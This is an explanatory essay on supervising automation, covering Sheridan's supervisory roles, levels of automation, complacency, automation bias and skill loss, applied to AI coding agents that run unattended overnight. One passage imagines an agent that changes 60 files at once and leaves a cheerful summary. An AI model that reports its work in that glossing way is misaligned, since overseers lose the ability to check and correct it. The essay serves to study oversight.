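# Human handover and overtrust when AI systems work under reduced supervision

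## What it means to supervise a machine and to lose contact with it

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors progress while a machine makes the moment-to-moment adjustments. Pilots work this way with an autopilot, control-room staff with a power station and, more recently, software developers with AI systems that write code. The person responsible for watching, correcting or stopping the machine is called the overseer. Human factors research, the study of how people and equipment work together, has examined overseers since the 1960s. It has mostly studied overseers who were at their posts, whereas the overseer of an AI system that works through the night is usually somewhere else.

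*While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?* (Yuvanelis, 2026) describes one such night. Yuvanelis had written a scheduled job that started AI coding assistants between two and five in the morning, sent their work to a shared repository and left him a report. According to the report's headline, it had been a quiet night with no tasks ready to run. Each of the twelve lines below recorded that an assistant had finished work but the upload had failed, so he would have to do it by hand. Both the headline and the lines were wrong. Two projects had tasks waiting, but no assistant had started because the launch command could not find the assistant's program file, which had moved the day before. The job checked only once a minute whether an assistant was still running, so it recorded one that stopped in its first second as a one-minute run. A separate check for work not yet uploaded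 came back positive every time.

Yuvanelis's own script wrote the report; no AI model invented any of this. He had made the script write one even on empty nights, so that he would know from a missing report that the job had died, and the report arrived as expected. The same "push failed" sentence had appeared twelve times two nights earlier, after runs in which assistants had actually started, and he had not questioned it then. That two-night delay is a small example of detection lag, the time between a machine's harmful action and when its overseer discovers it.

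### The five roles of a supervisor

The engineer Thomas Sheridan did most to work out what a supervisor of machines does. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, take the term "supervisory control" from an analogy with office life. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarise the results for the manager. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how intelligent the staff are. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also "closes the loop", which means that it measures the effect of its own action and corrects the next one, with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. In a looser sense, it expands a command into detailed steps and carries them out without this feedback. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a supervisor, who sees everything through the computer, may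 be unable to tell whether it is closing the loop. The difference matters once the supervisor leaves, since only a machine that closes the loop can correct itself in the meantime.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces the idea to Sheridan's interest in communication delay on long space flights, meaning the time a message takes to travel one way between machine and overseer. Sheridan proposed dividing the intelligence between the ground and the spacecraft.

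Sheridan gives the supervisor five roles:

- Planning is deciding what the machine should do and when it should stop.
- Teaching (the 1984 text has "instructing") is putting the plan into a form that the machine can execute.
- Monitoring is watching normal operation and making small adjustments.
- Intervening is breaking in to stop a task, start another or take over by hand.
- Learning is drawing from experience whatever will make the next plan better.

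The list is a convenience, and its length varies. In a short essay, *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions, including diagnosing problems as a separate function.

The roles run at different speeds. Monitoring is a fast loop of looking and adjusting. Intervening leads back to teaching at longer intervals, because a person who has stopped a machine usually has to give it new instructions. The slowest loop leads from learning back to planning. A weakening connection therefore disrupts the fastest roles first. A delay of seconds can spoil fine adjustments, and a delay of hours rules out most interventions, but planning and learning can continue with delays of days.

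The overseer has to finish planning and teaching before contact is lost, for circumstances that nobody has yet seen. Learning has to wait until afterwards and can be no better than the record, which in Yuvanelis's case was false. Monitoring and intervening are impossible while contact is lost, and intervening is the role for which engineers most wanted a person. Sheridan and Hennessy report the prevailing belief of 1984 that, for most complex processes, a human supervisor was far better than any computer-based optimal control system in nonroutine circumstances, partly because nobody could define "better" in such circumstances precisely enough for a computer to use. Computers have improved enormously since then, but it is still difficult to write down in advance what one would want in an unforeseen situation.

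In their example of a nuclear power station, emergency systems start automatically for extreme abnormalities, and operators follow up. Operators handle less threatening failures entirely by themselves. A machine without an overseer therefore needs a way to deal with moderate trouble as well as disaster. The usual minimum is a fallback state, which the machine enters by itself when it cannot continue safely or reach an overseer.

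### Four conditions of contact

The word "unattended" covers several situations that differ in what the overseer can still do.

| The overseer | Monitoring | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| watches continuously | as events happen | at once |
| is on call | little or none until an alert arrives | after noticing the alert and catching up |
| is reached after a delay | of past events only | after a round trip, by which time things may have changed |
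| is out of contact | none that can help in time | none before the machine must act |

A little notation makes the boundaries clearer. Let *d* be the communication delay, *r* the time the overseer needs to notice a message, understand it and decide, and *T* the longest time the machine can wait before it must act. An answer is of use only if

2*d* + *r* ≤ *T*.

When an overseer is on call, *d* is close to zero and *r* accounts for nearly all the wait. This arrangement relies on the takeover request, a machine's signal that a person must resume control or make a decision, and on the handover that follows, a transfer of authority between machine and person (handovers can go in either direction). When an overseer is very far away, *d* dominates, however alert that person is. A machine is out of contact when no overseer can receive a message and answer before the machine must act, either because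 2*d* + *r* exceeds *T* or because there is no channel. By this definition, a controller whose signals take an hour each way is in contact with a vehicle that can safely sit still until tomorrow, but a developer in the next room is out of contact with a program that will delete a folder in the next half-second.

Overseers are absent for different reasons, and the reason determines the remedy. Distance is the most predictable, because engineers can calculate the delay before the mission starts, but extra staff cannot shorten it. A link breaks without warning, and nobody knows when it will return. Meanwhile, the overseer cannot tell from silence whether all is well or the machine has stopped. Yuvanelis's rule that a report must come even on nights when nothing happened was an attempt to tell those two apart. When overseers are asleep or doing other work, the channel still works, so an organisation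 can in principle solve the problem by paying for a night shift.

The remaining, less obvious reason is that an overseer who is awake and at the desk may have too many machines. Sheridan and Hennessy treat this "fanning out", one supervisor and one computer serving many subordinate systems, as a sound principle of organisation, and Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, likewise expected one command station to supervise many robots. The limit depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. If each machine has a neglect time of 25 minutes and needs five minutes of attention per visit, one person can look after six of them in rotation. With a seventh, every machine waits 30 minutes between visits, so all seven perform below the acceptable level for part of every round.

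### Overtrust and its relatives

Human overseers are often unreliable even when they are present, and researchers have separate names for the ways they fail. These terms are easier to tell apart when they are all applied to the same person, such as a driver who follows a satellite navigation system.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that something or someone will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do in a given situation. For example, a driver overtrusts a navigation device by assuming that it has up-to-date information on road closures when its maps are two years old.

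Complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability and the stakes justify. For example, a driver stops glancing at road signs after a month of correct directions from a navigation system. Automation bias means accepting the machine's output when making a decision instead of looking for evidence oneself. The driver turns left because the screen shows left, and does not read the sign at the junction that points right.

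A good overseer has situation awareness. Hawley and colleagues, who study air defence crews, follow the engineer Mica Endsley in dividing it into perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. For example, a driver sees brake lights ahead, recognises the queue for the ferry and expects to miss the noon sailing. Someone who is out of the loop lacks the current knowledge or the practice needed to step in. A driver whose satnav fails, for instance, may not know which town they are in and may not have used a paper map in years.

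People overseeing a machine can fall out of the loop when they are busy as well as when they are idle. According to the FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's 2003 design standard, users cannot stay aware of a system passively, and an operator with too little to do may respond slowly in an emergency and lose skill over time. The same chapter also warns about automation that needs so much adjusting and watching that it draws the user away from the primary task.

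### Why more suspicion is not always better

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley explain why overseers should not simply trust machines less. They distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it or using it too little. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

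Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm catches 99 of every 100 faults and sounds wrongly in one of every 100 fault-free checks, and a fault is present in one check out of 10,000. In a million checks, the alarm will sound correctly 99 times and wrongly about 10,000 times. An operator who learns to ignore it will be right about roughly 99 of every 100 alarms, but will miss nearly every real fault. Making the alarm more sensitive, as a designer worried about overtrust naturally would, adds false alarms and can make disuse worse.

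A person's trust in a machine should match its capability, and Lee and See call this match calibration. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between what a machine does well and what it does badly. General suspicion lowers trust in everything the machine does without improving resolution. It stops a driver from believing a two-year-old map, but it also persuades the driver to ignore a correct warning of ice. Sheridan and Hennessy had already noted that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its real merits, and that those who trust it too little spend their time checking low-level functions until they would rather do the job themselves.

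Lee and See distinguish overtrust, which is an attitude, from misuse and disuse, which are behaviors, because time pressure and workload also affect whether people rely on a machine. Absence is an extreme example of a circumstance that affects reliance. An overseer at the controls can stop relying on the machine at any moment, but one who goes to bed has decided to rely on it until morning and will keep doing so, even if doubts arise overnight, unless they get up.

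### AI agents as the machine under supervision

An AI agent is an AI model equipped with tools that let it take actions over many steps. To act, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as which command to run, which file to edit or what message to send. The surrounding software executes the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. An approval prompt is a request for a person to permit one proposed action before the agent carries it out.

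An agent can therefore be more automated in some functions than in others. For example, it may search files freely but need permission to change one. The level of automation is how much of a given function the machine performs without the person, which Sheridan graded on a ten-step scale. The degree of automation is the overall amount, combining which functions are automated and how far each one is.

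PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) describes the older way of working as a loop with a person inside it, who wrote a prompt, read the response and decided what to ask next. The work stopped when that person went to get coffee. By spring 2026 the coding agents Codex and Claude Code had commands that keep an agent working towards a goal without a prompt at each step. AI Central's newsletter article *Building Around the Builders* describes a further step, in which Claude Code runs on a schedule or in response to events in a repository. One such feature can file a repair for a broken build before the developer has any reason to look. The article points out that a developer who sits with an agent continuously checks what it reads and produces, and that scheduled runs remove this check.

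Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it runs. Developers cannot test every sequence of actions beforehand, because agents are useful precisely when nobody has to specify the sequence, and people who review only the finished output miss errors. Some of these errors will be silent defects, which pass the visible checks and give no outward sign of failure. For example, a billing program might pass all its tests but round every invoice the wrong way. This is a position paper, and its claim that overseeing agents wears down the overseer rests largely on research into other kinds of automation. But if the authors are right that agents need supervision during the run, an absent overseer has lost the part of the job that is hardest to replace.

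The older research may not fully carry over to AI agents, for two reasons. An autopilot or a reactor's emergency system does a limited number of things, which its designers could list, while an agent with command-line access can do almost anything its permissions allow. Also, the pilots and operators in most studies were present and could have looked but did not, whereas a sleeping developer cannot look. The evidence has to show how far careful preparation before an absence and careful checking after it can make up for the lack of monitoring and intervention during it, and which actions an agent should not take until somebody answers.

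## Levels of automation and what they do to the overseer

Designers settle how much a machine may do by itself long before anyone has to supervise it, and their choice affects how well the supervisor can step in later. The best-known scale for describing that choice comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance, and especially how they work the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors while searching for an object and recovering it. Their scale has ten levels:

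1. The person does the whole job and gives it to the computer only to carry out.
2. The computer works out what the options are.
3. The computer works out the options and recommends one, which the person is free to ignore.
4. The computer picks an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer picks an action and announces it early enough for the person to stop it.
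7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, does it if so, and reports only if it decides to.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for an overseer who may be away, because a machine that gets no answer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person hears afterwards. Yuvanelis, who wanted a report every morning even if nothing had run, had in effect put his night job at level 7. The report he received was false, and none of the levels covers that case.

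When Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reprinted the scale in 2000, they changed some of the wording. At level 1, the computer now gave no help. Level 6 had originally given the person plenty of time to stop the machine, but the new wording allowed only a restricted time for a veto, and a slow link can use up that time.

### Four functions instead of one scale

The ten levels mostly describe who makes a decision. In the same article of 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens observed that a machine can also take over the work that leads up to a decision and the work that follows it. They therefore proposed a separate level for each of four functions:

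- Information acquisition is sensing and filtering, for example drawing a nurse's attention to an abnormal reading.
- Information analysis is combining what has come in, for example into a diagnosis.
- Decision selection is choosing what to do, for example recommending a drug and a dose.
- Action implementation is doing it, for example with an automatic infusion pump.

The level of automation for each function can vary almost independently. A hospital can automate diagnosis completely and leave the treatment to a doctor, or let a doctor's diagnosis trigger a treatment that a computer selects. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant the model as a design procedure. The designer picks a provisional level for each function and asks how it would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. The designer then adjusts the levels based on how reliable the machine is and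 how much harm a wrong action could cause.

Suppose a developer lets a coding agent work on a billing program while she sleeps. The agent may read anything in the repository, edit files and run tests without asking, but it needs her approval to deploy the new version to customers.

| Function | Editing and testing | Deploying |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the agent chooses which files and logs to read | High: the agent collects the test results |
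| Analysing it | High: the agent works out why a test fails | High: the agent assesses whether the new version is ready |
| Deciding | About level 7: the agent picks a fix and reports it in the morning | Level 5: the agent proposes a release and she approves or refuses |
| Acting | High: the agent changes the files | Level 5: the agent releases the version only after a yes |

If this agent had to be given a single number, either 5 or 7 would be defensible. A 5 reflects the fact that a person decides whether customers ever see the work, but not that she relies on a diagnosis, a summary and tests that all came from the agent. If the agent has misunderstood how the company rounds its invoices, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding and pass. A 7 omits the fact that no customer can be affected before morning. Averaging the two to 6 would be inaccurate, because level 6 describes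 a veto and nobody has set one up.

Even the full table leaves out things she would want to know before going to bed, such as whether a test can touch live customer data and whether anyone can reverse a release.

Researchers have since designed scales specifically for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The billing agent's owner is an approver for deployment and close to an observer for everything else, so a single label has the same problem as a single number. Naming the human role is still useful because it prompts the question of whether the person can fill that role at three in the morning, when they may be asleep and unable to approve anything.

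### The predicted trade-off

To study how automation affects people, researchers need a way to compare how automated systems are. Onnasch and colleagues, whose 2014 meta-analysis is the main attempt to pool the evidence, use three rules to define the degree of automation. With everything else equal, a system is more automated if it has a higher level of automation within a function, or if it automates a later function. A system that does both is also more automated.

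The degree of automation is a ranking without units, and it cannot rank every pair of systems. For example, one agent might investigate faults entirely by itself but have no permission to change the code, while another looks only at the files it receives but can change them after a person approves. The first has a higher level of automation at an early function, the second has some automation at a later one, and there is no rule for weighing one against the other. Onnasch and colleagues did not consider such pairs, and none of the studies they collected had compared any.

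The theory predicts that as the degree of automation rises, performance in routine conditions improves and the person's workload falls. It also predicts that the person's situation awareness falls, and that they perform worse when the automation fails and they have to do the job by hand. Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

When a machine takes over part of a task, the person overseeing it has attention to spare and usually uses it for something else, which is often the reason for buying the machine. The person then loses track of the process (a pilot on autopilot may not know the altitude) or of the machine's settings (the pilot may not know which mode the autopilot is in). Neither gap does any harm until the machine fails and the person has to work out what is happening before responding. The developer who sleeps for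 eight hours while the system works is an extreme case.

More automation can still be worthwhile, depending on how much it saves when things go well, how much damage it adds when they go wrong, and how often they go wrong. Suppose that letting an agent make fixes instead of only proposing them saves its owner 20 minutes after each normal night but adds ten hours to the repair after a bad one. The time saved equals the time lost when one night in 31 goes wrong. If failures are rarer than that, she saves time overall, even though each failure is far worse.

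The shape of the curve also matters. If performance after a failure stayed level up to some high degree of automation and dropped only beyond it, designers could automate up to that point without making failures harder to handle. Many had hoped for a similar point in the middle of the scale.

### What the experiments found

Much of that hope came from an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The program's role ranged from none, to giving advice, to acting with the participant's consent, to full automation. Then the program failed and the participants had to decide for themselves.

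People who had worked with more automation took longer to decide, and their situation awareness had been lower beforehand. They had understood less of what the information meant, though even those under full automation had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from working something out to passively following along. Intermediate levels of automation kept people working on the decision and preserved more of their awareness.

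Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) ran a similar comparison with a simulated telerobot, a robot that a person operates from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank had written their scale for this kind of work. Higher degrees of automation were associated with somewhat better routine performance and much lower reported workload, but also with lower situation awareness and worse recovery when participants had to take over by hand.

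Other experiments found no such pattern, or found it only for some measures, and most were too small to be conclusive on their own. Onnasch and colleagues therefore searched for studies from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation, and found 18. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers used rankings. Within each study, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated, then ranked the results, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

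Kendall's tau measures the correlation between the two rankings. It is +1 if the more automated version always scored higher, −1 if it always scored lower, and 0 if there was no pattern.

| As the degree of automation rises | Studies | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
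| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Performance by hand after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |

The average effects are all in the predicted direction, but only the gain in routine performance is secure. Workload fell in six studies, did not change in four and rose sharply in two. Situation awareness fell in five studies, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Of the nine studies that measured performance after a failure, five found a loss, three found essentially no effect and one found a difference in the opposite direction.

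A tau of −0.34 measures how consistently performance got worse, not how much worse it got, so people could have needed two more seconds or twenty more minutes. A study that compared just two versions can score only +1, 0 or −1.

The result that designers quote most often is that the loss becomes steep when the machine goes from gathering and analysing information to also selecting the action. Onnasch and colleagues picked out the six studies that compared versions on either side of this boundary. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. They suggest that people remember a situation better when they choose the action themselves, much as they remember words they have produced better than words they have read. They advise designers who worry about failures to keep people at least somewhat involved in choosing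 and carrying out actions. They also reject the older advice that medium automation is best, because they found no degree below which automation did no harm.

Only two of the six studies behind the −0.90 measured performance after a failure, with taus of −0.82 and −1. Three Berlin researchers, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The trouble could plausibly begin at the boundary, and the proposed mechanism fits what Endsley and Kiris saw, but two experiments from one laboratory cannot establish that the boundary holds in general.

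If the finding does hold, it is awkward for agents that edit code overnight. Such an agent selects its own actions hundreds of times before morning, so it crosses the boundary with its first edit, even if its work needs approval later. An agent that spent the night investigating and left the developer three possible repairs to choose from would not cross it. She would get less finished work, but she might be better able to fix things if the agent was wrong.

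### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can show a loss of awareness, but not how years of automation affect a person's ability. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined these long-term effects in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article mainly about industrial process control that most later writers in the field have drawn on.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) begins with the designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to automate as much of the operator's work as possible. Designers make mistakes too, and their mistakes are a major source of the problems operators face. The designer also leaves the operator whatever tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary mix and often hard, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

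An operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, so the job then calls for more skill than usual. But automation has removed the practice that maintains this skill. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few well-judged adjustments, whereas someone out of practice overcorrects, waits to see what happens and corrects again. Knowledge fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often. She noted that many automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The most successful systems, in which people hardly ever need to step in, may therefore need the largest investment in training.

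Her point about awareness applies to anyone returning from an absence. Operators in process plants commonly arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency has no time for this. The automation may also have hidden the problem. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, and the operator then takes over a plant that is already far from normal.

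Later evidence suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their skills at scanning the instruments and handling the controls were mostly intact, even in those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks. The sample is small, but the pattern should worry anyone who supervises knowledge work, which is mostly mental.

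A study in medicine suggests that the decline can be quick. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or in workload could account for some of the drop. The system only pointed out possible polyps, so it did not cross the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues drew between supporting a person's analysis and choosing the action. If the system did cause the decline, leaving the choice of action to a person does not protect every skill that the person needs.

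### Whether the trade-off holds for professionals

The sharpest criticism of the meta-analysis comes from Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), who have spent two decades studying complex process control in realistic simulators. Their presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, lists studies from 1997 onwards, many of them from the simulator laboratory of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. They had expected the theory to predict what control-room operators would do, but it had been of little use.

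Their objection, which Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, set out in full, starts from who took part. Only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students, and most of the 18 were laboratory exercises in which participants juggled several tasks after a few hours of training. The four exceptions look nothing like the average:

- Airline pilots in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the complete cockpit, performed better in routine conditions with more automation (a tau of +1).
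- Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any of the six measures.
- Active-duty military personnel working on a futuristic task with unmanned aircraft showed no effect on routine performance or situation awareness.
- Other military personnel, who had no expertise in the task they were given, performed worse in routine conditions with more automation (−0.82).

For routine performance, the 12 student studies with a result have a mean tau of 0.66, and the four others have a mean of 0.05. Those four results range from −0.82 to +1, so their mean is weak evidence about professionals, but it does not support applying the student figure to them.

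Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own study of licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scope simulator. They compared four levels of procedure automation, in which the computer carries out more or fewer of the steps in the written operating procedures. Routine performance and workload did not change, but situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. The effect was large (a partial eta-squared of 0.30, meaning that the level of automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation left once other factors were set aside). Situation awareness may have risen because trained operators use the attention they save to watch the plant, whereas students with no deeper knowledge of the system cannot put it to good use.

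Jamieson and Skraaning's case has a gap on the most important point, the prediction about failures that worries safety engineers. They tabulate five professional or military studies, including their own, but only the one with air traffic controllers has a figure for performing the main task by hand after a failure, and that figure is zero. So there was hardly any evidence from professionals for or against the failure half of the trade-off.

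Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tried to test the trade-off directly by having expert operators perform realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator, and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that weaknesses in the simulation, measures and results limit what anyone can conclude from the experiment. They argued that it had failed to create the conditions under which the effect should appear.

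This type of reply is fair, but it can become too easy, because almost any study with professionals will be small and untidy enough for a critic to call it an improper test. Licensed operators are scarce, full-scope simulators are expensive, and a realistic failure is messier than a program that stops giving advice. If defenders of the trade-off want it to guide control room design, they also need to show that it occurs in control rooms, which the 2014 meta-analysis did not do.

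David Kaber, whose own experiments are among the 18, takes a position between the two camps. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he accepts that results from individual experiments conflict and that laboratory tasks have been too artificial, but he wants to keep the models because designers find them useful and human factors researchers have nothing better to offer. He would make the models more detailed and add influences such as trust and teamwork. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will fix predictions that have failed so far. They cite Jordan's 1963 remark that when hard work in a science leads to a dead end, the fault probably lies in its concepts rather than in a shortage of facts.

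The debate has since shifted to what should count as a failure. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson examined several airline accidents and argued that automation fails in more complicated ways than experimenters usually simulate. Critics replied that the pair had still not refuted the lumberjack effect, and that their account of failure neglected the barriers that normally keep a fault from becoming an accident. The point about complicated failures is a strong one for AI agents. In the classic experiment, participants know that the automation has broken down, so the results may not carry over to silent defects.

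Studies of partially automated driving also disagreed, so Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some studies had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, while others had found that workload was much the same as in manual driving. Findings on how often drivers look away from the road were also mixed.

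Part of this dispute doesn't apply to an overseer who is away, because Jamieson and Skraaning's operators had the plant's displays in front of them throughout. Expertise may still help absent overseers make sense of what they find when they return, but neither side designed its experiments to measure that.

### Objections to levels as such

Some critics would reject the levels even if the predictions held, partly because of the experience of people who tried to use them. A US aviation working group reported in 2013 that several airlines' policies had at first defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. But pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off in many combinations, which do not fit a single ranking from less to more automation. After some experience, the airlines let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.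 Jamieson and Skraaning, who cite the report, also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling. A speaker whose technical group had discussed the levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who design robots and software to work alongside people, make the more basic objection that a scale of levels treats work as something to divide, so that the person gives up whatever work the machine takes on. They argue that people and machines working together depend on each other throughout, and that the designer's main job is to support that dependence. Each must be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it if necessary.

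Two agents that work overnight can both be at level 7, since they do the whole job and report afterwards, yet leave their owner with very different work the next morning. One makes its changes in small steps that she can undo separately, and marks the places where it had to guess what she wanted. The other makes a single change to 60 files and leaves a cheerful summary.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate axes, so a design can be high on both. A modern camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer frames the picture, chooses the moment and can override any setting. In his view, the one-dimensional scale, on which more automation must mean less human control, has kept designers from looking for such combinations.

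Defenders can reply that much of this criticism applies to the 1978 scale but not to the 2000 model, which already allows a system to have high automation for one function and low automation for another. Endsley argued in 2018 that the level of automation remains a key part of design, alongside other choices such as how the system displays what it is doing. A team of people and machines still needs a rule about who may act without asking, even if the machine is called a teammate.

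The camera also depends on a photographer who is holding it. When the overseer is absent, the control that Shneiderman wants has to come from limits set beforehand, such as which folders an agent may change, and from restricting the agent to changes that the owner can undo. Within those limits, somebody still has to decide what the agent does when it asks a question and gets no answer. Levels 5 and 6 of the old scale differ on this point, so the scale is still a clear way to write down this one rule.

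## Why overseers stop checking reliable machines

People can stop checking a machine even when they have full authority over it and every display within reach. This usually begins while the machine is working well. For example, a control-room operator has a computer that diagnoses faults. In her first week she confirms every diagnosis by reading three gauges, and all the diagnoses are right. With each success she expects fewer failures, so reading the gauges seems less worth the half-minute it takes. She has other work waiting, so she drops to two gauges, then one. Nothing bad happens, because the diagnoses would have been right anyway, and so the shorter check seems sensible. She then accepts the first wrong diagnosis because it looks like the hundred before it.

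Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe this as a self-reinforcing loop. Correct results raise trust, higher trust reduces checking, and reduced checking usually has no bad consequences. An opposing loop starts when the operator notices a failure, loses trust and checks more. But once she has stopped checking, she will miss some of the failures that would have made her start again, and she will remember the machine as more reliable than it was.

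### Steady reliability and competing work

The first experimental evidence came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work through four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on track by hand and managed its fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

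After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its misses than people using the one with alternating reliability. Both groups had the same steering and fuel management tasks, so workload alone cannot explain the gap. When participants only had to monitor, they caught the misses very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

Complacency in this experiment therefore appeared only when people had other tasks competing for their attention and the machine's reliability stayed constant. One of the constant conditions used a routine with low reliability, although people usually cite the experiment as a warning about highly reliable machines. Consistent reliability seems to matter as well as high reliability.

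If successes reduce vigilance, a longer run of them should reduce it more. Reichenbach and colleagues tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed each fault and repaired it once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. To check a diagnosis, participants clicked on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. The experimenters warned all participants that the aid was imperfect and told them to always cross-check it. Some participants received a critical wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and others after 20.

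Among people who had not seen the aid fail before, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The number of earlier successes had no statistically significant effect, and the small difference ran opposite to the prediction. Trust ratings rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but the share of the necessary readings that people opened did not change significantly over two hours. The experiment therefore supports the idea that success increases trust, but not that trust reduces checking. Two hours in a laboratory, straight after an explicit warning, may be too short for people to form a habit that develops over months at work.

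### Why experts and teams are also affected

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. An aircraft drifts at once if nobody steers it, but an automated task usually keeps working if nobody watches it, so giving it less attention is reasonable most of the time. Automation bias also saves effort, because looking for evidence against the answer on the screen takes time.

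Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. Their account helps explain why. Practice improves performance, but an expert still cannot read two displays at once. An experienced operator also remembers more times when the machine was right.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulation made about as many automation-bias errors as people working alone. Each crew member may assume that the other has checked, and both may treat the computer as a colleague who has already checked.

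Attention can also fail after a person has opened the right display. In the life-support experiment, 11 of the 88 participants accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. Six of them had not opened every reading they needed. The other five had, but when the experimenters questioned them immediately afterwards, four seemed to have been little aware, or not aware at all, of what they had looked at. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of mouse clicks would have made all five look thorough, and an organisation that treats an opened file as proof of review can be misled in the same way.

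Wrong advice from a machine is also harder to deal with than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues found that when a system failed for the first time after repeated perfect performance, wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more than missing advice did. When no advice appears, the operator at least knows there is something left to work out.

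### What calibrated trust rests on

Calibrated trust, in Lee and See's sense, can rise as long as the evidence justifies it. They describe three kinds of evidence: performance (what the machine has done and how reliably), process (how it works), and purpose (what its designers built it to do).

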